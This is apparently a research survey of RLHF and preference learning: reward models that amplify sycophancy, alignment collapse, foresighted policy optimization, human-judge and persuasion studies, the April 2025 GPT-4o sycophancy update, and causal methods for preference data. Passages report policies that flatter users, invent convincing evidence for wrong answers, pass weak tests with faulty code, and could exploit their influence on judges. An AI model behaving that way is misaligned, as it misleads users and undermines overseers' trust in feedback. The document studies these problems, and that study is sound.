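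Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The differences in average score were measured on answers from a different model, so they predicted the direction of the change for answers that were not used to measure them.

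These results show that ordinary reward models can amplify an unwanted trait, but not that bundling caused the amplification. The people whose labels trained the reward models may simply have preferred agreement, the explanation Shapira and colleagues favour. To tell the two explanations apart, the same people would have to compare matched answers, as GPT-4.1 did for the word "AI".

### The policy's effect on the next reward model

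Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, although the developer will refit it to the answers that the policy goes on to write. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate what this leaves out. Let θ now stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and φ for those of the reward model. Two functions describe the loop:

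- J(θ, φ) is the average score that the policy earns, minus the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.
- L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average loss on the policy's answers, including any penalty on its own parameters.

For each policy, refitting gives the reward model φ*(θ) that minimizes L. After the refit, the policy's result is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). Writing derivatives as subscripts, the chain rule gives

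dF/dθ = J_θ + J_φ · (dφ*/dθ).

To find the last factor, note that L_φ = 0 at the best fit, whatever the policy. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives L_φθ + L_φφ · (dφ*/dθ) = 0. Solving it and substituting the result gives the full gradient:

dF/dθ = J_θ − J_φ · L_φφ⁻¹ · L_φθ.

J_θ, the ordinary term, measures how the score changes with the policy while the reward model stays the same. PPO follows only this term. The second term accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model. L_φθ measures how strongly a change in the policy pulls the reward model away from its present fit. L_φφ is the curvature of the loss, and the greater it is, the less the reward model's parameters move in response to that pull. J_φ converts this movement into a change in the policy's score.

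An invented example shows why the second term matters. Suppose a policy always writes answers of y paragraphs, their true value is 8y − 2y², and there is no penalty. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points, φ, per paragraph, and the developer refits it to the current answers by minimizing squared error. The best fit is φ = 8 − 2y.

| Paragraphs (y) | True value | Ordinary term (φ) | Second term | Full gradient |
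|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

After each refit, the reward model scores the current answers exactly right. At two paragraphs, for instance, it awards 2 × 4 = 8 points. However, the ordinary term of the gradient stays positive until the answers reach four paragraphs and are worthless. The full gradient also accounts for the fall in points per paragraph as answers get longer, so it is zero at two paragraphs, the best length.

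Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. In a similar setting with a linear reward model and a penalty for large actions, they prove that, under conditions on the step size and the other constants, repeated training goes past the best point in its direction and settles beyond it. They argue that, in general, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and that by the time a refit corrects the mistake, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers.

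In the paragraph example, the reward model is too simple, and it sees only one length at a time. A reward model that could represent a curve and was fitted to answers of several lengths would learn that value falls after two paragraphs, and the ordinary term would then point in the right direction. An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports this. They trained a policy to choose a point in ten dimensions, where the true value peaked at 10, and fitted a small neural network to the policy's recent choices. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first approached the peak and then drifted away.

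Widening each of the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem. Keeping every past sample did too, but keeping the last 500 instead of the last 50 was not always enough. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all the data.

### A correction for the missing term

Gauthier and colleagues show that the second term acts like an extra reward for each answer. This reward is the inner product of two directions of change in φ: the one that would most raise the policy's average score, and the one that would result from counting this answer slightly more in the refit. Their method, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds this extra reward to the ordinary one.

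The exact version requires inverting L_φφ, which is impractical for a large reward model. They therefore ignore the curvature and count only an answer's effect on its own score. With squared-error fitting, this leaves

correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the answer's score, U is its true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily a change in the reward model's parameters would change the score. The correction penalizes overrated answers and gives underrated ones a bonus. For comparisons, the predicted probability that the answer wins, minus the true probability, takes the place of r − U.

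A developer does not know the true value, so a second version, called *lookahead*, estimates the error from the most recent refit. If the refit lowered a score, that score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment below, this estimate had the right sign for 93% of answers.

In the ten-dimensional experiment, FPO with the true values converged close to the peak. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), but Gauthier and colleagues found that this was false at all 81 points they checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version that includes curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

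They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original model served as the judge. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

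| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row overstates the benefit of foresight because that version had more information. It used the judge's preferences for all eight answers when choosing among them, while ordinary training used the judge only to label the chosen answer. Lookahead FPO is the fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each policy also comes from a single training run, so the test does not account for differences between runs.

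The judge's score for an answer depended on the probability the frozen model assigned to the text, not on whether the answer was true. The correction was meant to bring the policy closer to the judge's preferences, so better answers on TruthfulQA are only indirect evidence that it did. All three policies scored about 49% on a general knowledge test.

### Whether a foresighted policy could exploit its influence

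A policy that accounts for its effect on the next reward model might use that effect to raise the scores the model gives. Gauthier and colleagues observe that the extra reward gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. They still argue that accounting for this effect makes the policy correct itself. Their argument depends on the assumption about the labels that an answer's true value, or its true chance of winning a comparison, is fixed and beyond the policy's control.

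Under that assumption, the policy has little to gain in the simplest case, where the developer fits the reward model by squared error, the reward model has a free constant term, and each refit uses only the current policy's answers. The reward model's errors on those answers then average zero, so the average score equals the average true value. Apart from the penalty, the policy can raise its average score only by writing better answers.

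Comparisons give weaker protection because they determine only differences between scores. The protection also ends when the developer stops refitting the reward model. A policy could write excellent answers with a certain trait during refitting, then keep the trait and drop the quality afterwards. Hahm and colleagues' policy did not plan this, but their fitted reward model did favour the word without the quality, as such a plan would require. The simplified correction reduces the incentive for such a plan because it gives no credit for raising the scores of other answers.

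The assumption fails if the policy can change the judges. Foresight corrects the reward model's errors in predicting labels, but it does not correct labels that misstate how good an answer is. Suppose that in the paragraph example, each paragraph also persuades judges to add 4 undeserved points. The recorded value is then 12y − 2y². The full gradient leads to three paragraphs, with a true value of 6 instead of the possible 8, and ordinary training continues to six paragraphs, with a true value of −24.

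With human judges, Lookahead FPO could also give the policy a bonus for influencing them. It treats a rise in an answer's score after a refit as a sign that the reward model had underrated the answer, but the score might have risen because the assistant had persuaded people to prefer that kind of answer. The Llama experiment could not reveal this problem because the judge was a frozen model.

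## Studies of human judges and records from deployed systems

Most of the training experiments used automated judges that never changed. Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best and worst answers but did not test whether reading the answers changed what those people wanted.

Studies of people have to separate mistaken ratings from changed preferences. Someone gives a *mistaken rating* when they still want the same thing but misjudge which answer provides it, such as when a reader who wants correct answers approves a wrong one. Someone has a *changed preference* when what they want has changed. More time or better information can correct a mistaken rating but may not reverse a changed preference.

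### Interfaces that change the labels

People's labels can also change while the options and their preferences stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal. They taught all participants the scoring rules, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

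People can reasonably judge a path by its score so far, which most preference-learning methods assume they do, or by its *regret*, the number of points it gives up compared with the best possible driving. Suppose that each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. Path A makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while path B makes three moves towards the goal and collects none. A has the higher score so far (−1 compared with −3), but it ends six moves further from the goal, so B is 4 points better overall. Applied directly to these differences, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge who uses the score picks A 88% of the time and a judge who uses regret picks B 98% of the time.

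Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other in three ways, each with a randomly assigned control group:

- *Display*: the screen showed each path's score or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- *Training*: participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised judging by it. In a follow-up, they then judged paths in a different game.
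- *Wording*: the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered a question about "better immediate outcomes" or one about "better decision-making".

The table shows how often labels agreed with the target rule in the first two experiments and the follow-up:

| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention, control) | Agreement in control group | Agreement after intervention |
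|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Score | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

The wording experiment had nine people per group. Only the question about immediate outcomes moved labels significantly towards its target, and the effect was small. In a version of the game with random events, neither the question about decision-making nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved labels in the intended direction. The new question moved them towards a rule that it was not meant to promote.

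The significance tests treat each label as a separate observation, although the more than 400 labels in each group came from nine or ten people. One person's labels tend to resemble each other, so the p-values make the evidence from these small groups look stronger than it is. The display experiment is more convincing because it had about 40 people per group.

These results are a warning for preference learning because people who knew the same scoring rules gave different labels depending on the screen they saw or the instructions they received. Participants trained to judge by score rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, yet three-quarters of their labels followed it. An assistant that writes part of what judges see could shift their labels in a similar way without anyone intending it.

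But a developer can also use the effect to make labels fit the model that will learn from them. At almost every dataset size, reward functions fitted to labels made with the displays led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's labels. Training people on the score rule also made their labels fit the assumed model better, but those labels produced worse reward functions, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a lack of identifiability.

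### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Mistaken ratings are easiest to measure when each question has a known answer. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to check each computer program. The evaluators were paid more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

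| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

After RLHF, the policy's answers were barely more correct, if at all. The first two columns of percentages cover only questions that both policies got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the policy could answer. Evaluators spent at least as long on the answers written after RLHF as on the earlier ones. After RLHF, the policy invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

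However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code for their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, and found that the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens (word pieces) of passages about 5,000 tokens long. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it.

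Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They didn't retest the other two setups or repeat the human part of the study.

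The evaluators approved more wrong answers, so people can misjudge fluent answers at these rates when time is short. But the study provides little evidence of how often RLHF produces such answers when the policy and the reward model have the information they need, because missing information may explain much of the increase.

### How far conversations shift opinions

An assistant can also change what people believe and intend to do about a question that has no verifiable answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less agreeable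 version. In the other experiment, participants read replies about invented disputes in which a crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

Agreeable behaviour can affect ratings even when it does not shift opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to agree mildly and one to agree strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

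The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, although with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. The satisfaction ratings may accurately reflect how people felt. If so, they are not biased, but training on them would still make the assistant less accurate under pressure.

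*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that an AI may shift opinions in spoken conversations even when nobody has told it to persuade. The largest effects came from AIs that argued a position. Those told to argue that something had not gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 points on average, while those told to argue the opposite moved them by 0.38 points the other way.

### How long the shifts last

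*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about something unrelated. After 5 to 10 months, 2,782 participants rated the same position again. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

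In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to charity, raising the average donation by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

More of a chatbot's persuasive effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the shift caused by a conversation with GPT-4o was still present after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no fading after two weeks. The gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots, on an index of movement in the direction the chatbot argued for, was 0.11 at first and 0.13 two weeks later. But that study had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant (p = 0.043) with two outliers removed.

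Developers who retrain every week could therefore collect several rounds of labels before the effect of one conversation has worn off. Regular users would also have new conversations in the meantime, and these experiments did not test the effect of repeated conversations. However, most of the AIs had instructions to persuade, so their effects were probably larger than those of an ordinary assistant. The experiments also measured opinions about politics and morality instead of preferences between answers.

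People may have changed their opinions partly because they learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims a persuader made. When they limited the AI to the message length and speed of a human debater, its effect fell by 4.2 points. However, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false. A changed opinion can rest on good information or on errors the person didn't notice, and researchers could not tell which from a later preference label.

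### Choosing an AI again after using one

Preferences for the AI itself matter more directly to a company that learns from its own users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned each a partner at random for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

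That gap of 25 points looks like a strong effect of using AI, but the published counts suggest a different reading:

| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The preference for AI rose by about 2 points after a chat with an AI and fell by about 17 after a chat with a person. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore seems to come from people who warmed to human strangers after talking to one. The experiment had no group that skipped the chat, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

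The ratings also depended on whether people had wanted an AI or a human partner. Those who had wanted an AI rated it above a human partner on empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. Those who had wanted a human saw little or no advantage in the AI, even though an automated judge rated its replies equally empathetic in both groups. Outside an experiment, most ratings of a chatbot come from people who chose to use it, so they overrepresent people who already favor chatbots.

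A longer study with OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Shi and colleagues analyzed 981 participants, who had been randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal-topics group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the free-choice group. In the impersonal-topics group, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%.

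The personal and impersonal groups already differed by 11 points at the start. If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The study enrolled 2,539 people, and dropouts or exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The personal group still shifted more after the analysis adjusted for initial preferences.

Even a genuine shift in preference isn't necessarily a change in taste. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have just learned something about it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a fixed distortion in how people judge an experience can't be detected from their choices alone, so these people's later choices can't confirm that they judged the experience accurately.

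### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

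Before the release, OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares versions of a model by giving them to different users. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response.

If the test users did like the new version, the A/B test estimated their approval correctly, but it did not measure whether the answers were good for them. Thumbs-up ratings come from the people the assistant is flattering, whereas a paid judge usually compares answers addressed to someone else. Chandna and colleagues also describe annotator feedback as importantly different from user feedback.

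The case does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspects that several changes together contributed to the flattery, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment. It described the decision in detail but did not publish the weight it gave to the ratings or the results of the A/B test, so outsiders cannot check its explanation of what caused the flattery.

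### Logs of clicks and ratings

Random assignment can establish what caused a change, but most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and even the ten-month follow-up tested the effect of brief conversations. Logs can cover years of ordinary use, but causes are harder to identify in them because people choose what to use and when to respond, while the system selects what they see.

Click logs from recommender systems are a simple example. Suppose that 80% of visitors notice the first item on a page and 10% notice the tenth. If 20% of those who notice either item click on it, the first gets clicks from 16% of visitors and the tenth from 2%. The log would be the same if everyone had noticed both items and the first were eight times as appealing. A recommender that learned from these clicks would keep the first item at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

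In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

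In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The replies may have caused the approval, but the same pattern could arise in other ways:

- People who seek this kind of help may rate everything more generously, which would be confounding.
- Dissatisfied users may be less likely to leave a rating after such a conversation, which would be selection.
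- Earlier conversations may have taught users to want this kind of reply, which would be influence.

Selection alone could have a large effect. If 60% of users are satisfied with risky conversations, but dissatisfied users rate them half as often as satisfied users do, 75% of the ratings will be thumbs-up.

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to them. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun to trust the assistant with more personal matters.

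In the conversations, users occasionally came back to say that they regretted sending a personal message Claude had drafted, because the words had not been their own. If any of them had given the draft a thumbs-up when it arrived, it would still be labelled a success in the ratings used to train a reward model.

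## Field designs for preference data: random assignment, instruments and reweighting

Ratings from ordinary use often fit several explanations, but developers control the system, so they can randomize part of what people see, write comparisons that the policy would not produce, or correct for how labels came to be in the dataset.

### Candidate instruments

An instrument for an answer feature such as technical language must change that feature (relevance), be unrelated to the judge's state (independence) and affect the label only through that feature (exclusion). Randomly assigning the instrument guarantees independence but not the other two conditions.

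| Candidate | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned model version | Holds if the versions differ in the feature | Holds among everyone assigned, but may fail among those who choose to leave a rating | Usually fails, because versions differ in many features |
| Sampling seed | Weak if the policy's answers vary little | Holds for the first answer to a prompt | Usually fails, for the same reason |
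| Answer order | Fails, because the answers stay the same | Holds | Fails, because position can sway judges directly |
| Random instruction to use more or less of the feature | Can be strong | Holds | Holds if the instruction leaves the rest of the answer alone |

Randomly assigning versions can show which version people prefer as a whole. It can't show how much of that preference is due to length, accuracy or warmth, because one instrument can't determine the weights of three features. Seeds have a further weakness when users can ask for another answer, because only people who disliked the first answer see the second, even though its seed is random.

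*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes an instrument that does not work. It suggests measuring the effect of a response's quality by randomly assigning templates that fix the format independently of the content. A template that leaves quality unchanged is not relevant, and one that changes both quality and format violates exclusion, because judges see the format too. Suppose judges give quality a weight of 1, and a template with headings raises quality by 0.5 and also adds 0.3 to the label by looking tidy. The label then rises by 0.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.6 instead of 1. The same templates would be a good instrument for measuring how much judges like the format.

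Without random assignment, a developer might compare ratings from before and after a release, but dates often fail the independence condition. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) found this problem on Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, where answers posted on Mondays scored significantly higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores followed the same pattern and rose and fell with page views, so the likely cause was traffic rather than better writing.

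Loghmani added "Happy Monday!", a greeting unrelated to quality, to the start of the Monday answers and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The word "Happy" appeared in 21.2% of answers after DPO, compared with 13.7% for a model that only imitated the data.

Randomized tests avoid this problem because the options are shown on the same dates to the same kinds of visitors. Loghmani also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the website Upworthy's tests of alternative headlines. On new pairs of headlines, the model scored 0.82 on a ranking measure where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

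### Instruments with logistic labels

The usual way to use an instrument in a linear model is *two-stage least squares*. The analyst first predicts the feature from the instrument, then regresses the label on that prediction. This method does not apply directly to choices between two answers, because the probability of choosing an answer follows a logistic curve.

Suppose judges compare a new model's answer with an old model's. A coin toss determines whether the new model is told to write more technically (r = 1) or less technically (r = −1). The new model also writes more technically for experts (s = 1) than for other users (s = −1), so its answer is more technical than the old one by z = r + s. Experts also like the new model for other reasons, so the chance that a judge picks its answer is the logistic function of θz + s, where the true value of θ is 1. Half the users are experts, but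 the developer has no record of which ones.

| Instruction | User | z | Chance of picking the new model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More technical | Expert | 2 | 95% |
| More technical | Other | 0 | 27% |
| Less technical | Expert | 0 | 73% |
| Less technical | Other | −2 | 5% |

The data for an ordinary fit show rates of 95%, 50% and 5% at z values of 2, 0 and −2. A weight of 1.5 fits these rates perfectly, so the confounding can't be detected from the fit.

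In the two-stage method, the predicted z is r. When r is 1, the average rate is 61%, which implies a weight of 0.45. The method removes the link between expertise and the instrument, but the differences between users do not average out on a nonlinear curve, so the estimate is now too low instead of too high.

The *control-function* method keeps z in the model and adds an estimate of what confounded it:

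1. Regress z on the instrument, and on any recorded facts such as the topic of the prompt. Keep the remainder, u, which is the part of z that these do not predict.
2. Fit a logistic model in which the score difference is θz + ρu.
3. Use θ as the corrected weight. If ρ is clearly different from zero, this is evidence of confounding.
4. Repeat both fits on resampled data to find the standard errors, because u is itself an estimate.

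In the example, u = z − r = s, so the assistant's behaviour shows who the experts are. The second fit gives θ = 1 and ρ = 1.

The method needs stronger assumptions than the linear estimator:

- The instrument meets the three conditions, and is fully independent of the judge's state and of the remainder.
- The remainder captures every part of the judge's state that is related to z.
- Both fitted equations have the right form.

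A yes-or-no feature usually violates the first assumption. Suppose an instruction to use tables raises the share of answers with a table from 20% to 80%. The remainder is then 0.2 or −0.8 with the instruction and 0.8 or −0.2 without it, so it depends on the instrument.

Part of a judge's state, such as a mood that the assistant did not detect, may also have no effect on the answers. This still shrinks the estimated weight, as unrecorded moods did in the earlier example, but it normally doesn't change the sign. To estimate how many people would choose an answer, a developer can average the predicted probabilities over all the values of u in the data.

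### When exposure changes the judge

In the earlier example of influence, people started with a weight of −0.5 on praise, and long use of a flattering assistant raised it to 0.5. Suppose half of the judges have had that long use, labels are numerical, and a coin toss decides how much praise each answer contains. The instrumental estimate of the weight is then zero. This is the correct average response to the answers shown, but no judge has a weight of zero, and people's weight before they used the assistant was −0.5.

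Assigning people to a version for longer does not recover their original preference. Suppose people initially give each unit of praise a weight of −0.5. A developer randomly assigns each person a flattering or a plain assistant for several months, then asks them to compare its answer with a standard one. The flattering assistant's answer has one more unit of praise than the standard answer and receives an average label of 0.5. The plain assistant's answer has no extra praise and receives an average label of zero. Dividing the difference in labels by the difference in praise gives 0.5 instead of the original −0.5. Exclusion fails for the original weight because the assignment affected the label through the months of exposure as well as through the answer.

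The 0.5 is still useful to a developer that wants to know how regular users will respond to a version. To find the original weight as well, the developer has to randomly assign each person an assistant to use for months, then randomize the amount of praise in the test answers.

Some judges may have had no preference beforehand. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding a real opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the context. For such judges, an instrument measures how they respond to an answer under one wording and one screen layout, and changing either could change the result.

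### Paired edits

In the earlier bundling example, judges gave quality a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of −0.5, but comparisons of the policy's own answers revealed only the sum. More samples from the same policy would only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

A *paired edit* changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest unchanged. Comparing the same answer with and without flattery gives the weight on flattery, and subtracting this from the sum of the two weights gives the weight on quality. The edit works because it creates an answer that the policy would almost never write.

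Hahm and colleagues used such pairs to test whether GPT-4.1 preferred the word "AI" itself. Developers can also train on them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that adds "causal" and "neutral" variations of answers to the training data so that reward models rely less on length and formatting. But if a developer decides in advance that a change is neutral, the data no longer measure whether judges care about it. This is reasonable for a feature that the developer wants the assistant to ignore, but the developer is then choosing what to reward rather than estimating people's preferences.

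Editors may also change more than they intend. Suppose rewriting an answer always lowers its quality by 0.1. When the editor removes flattery, the flattering original has a score advantage of −0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.3. When the editor adds flattery to a plain answer, the flattering version has an advantage of −0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.7. Both results are wrong, but their average is the true weight of −0.5. Editing in both directions cancels the damage if it is equally large both ways. It would not help if removing flattery also removed useful encouragement and adding flattery restored it.

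### Reweighting by the chance of being recorded

Random assignment and edits require new data. *Reweighting* tries to correct data that a company already has by counting each label in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the record. For example, suppose that users are more likely to rate conversations about coding than those about personal advice:

| Topic | Conversations | Satisfied users | Chance of leaving a rating | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
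|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 80% | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| Personal advice | 500 | 40% | 5% | 25 | 10 |

Of the 125 ratings, 72% are thumbs-up, but only 60% of all users were satisfied. Counting each coding rating 5 times and each advice rating 20 times gives 600 thumbs-up out of 1,000, which is the correct 60%.

If nobody rates advice conversations, reweighting cannot correct for the missing ratings. The coding ratings show that 400 of the 500 coding users were satisfied, but the 500 advice users could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied. The satisfied share of all 1,000 users could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

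Reweighting also fails if the chance of leaving a rating depends on something unrecorded, such as satisfaction itself. The developer would see the same ten thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down for advice if only 20% of those users were satisfied, and if 10% of the satisfied users and 3.75% of the dissatisfied ones left a rating. Overall satisfaction would then be 50%, but the developer would use the same weights as before and still estimate 60%.

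Randomization can supply the missing probabilities. In the earlier recommender example, the first item on a page got clicks from 16% of visitors and the tenth from 2%. The company could swap the two items for a random half of visitors. If only position matters, the tenth item will get clicks from 16% of visitors when it is at the top. If only appeal matters, it will still get 2%. If only position matters, a click in tenth place should count eight times as much as a click in first place.

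A reward model trained on comparisons is consistent without reweighting if it can represent people's preferences correctly, the policy selects pairs using only recorded labels, and the pairs vary enough. Weights matter when the reward model is too simple, because it then has to fit some answers well at the expense of others.

### Learning from copies and clicks

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use actions such as copying an answer as feedback. They assume that users copy an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to act, so an answer that nobody copied may still have satisfied the user.

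ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user likes it, and q, that a user who likes it would act on that, for example by copying it. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the chance that the user doesn't copy the answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The chance that a user who didn't copy it liked it anyway is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.7, or about 43%. The method therefore counts this uncopied answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked, refits the models that estimate p and q, and repeats.

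To test this, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which users would act. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
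| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, ordinary reweighting did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods are designed for data with explicit dislikes, so the adapted versions still treated uncopied answers as disliked.

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, but its theorem on unbiasedness assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. Copy logs alone do not guarantee this, because only the product of p and q can be estimated from them. For example, a copy rate of 30% is consistent with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, but also with p = 0.3 and q = 1. Separating p from q requires further assumptions, for instance about how each probability varies between answers. The simulated data may have fit the method's assumptions better than data from real users would.

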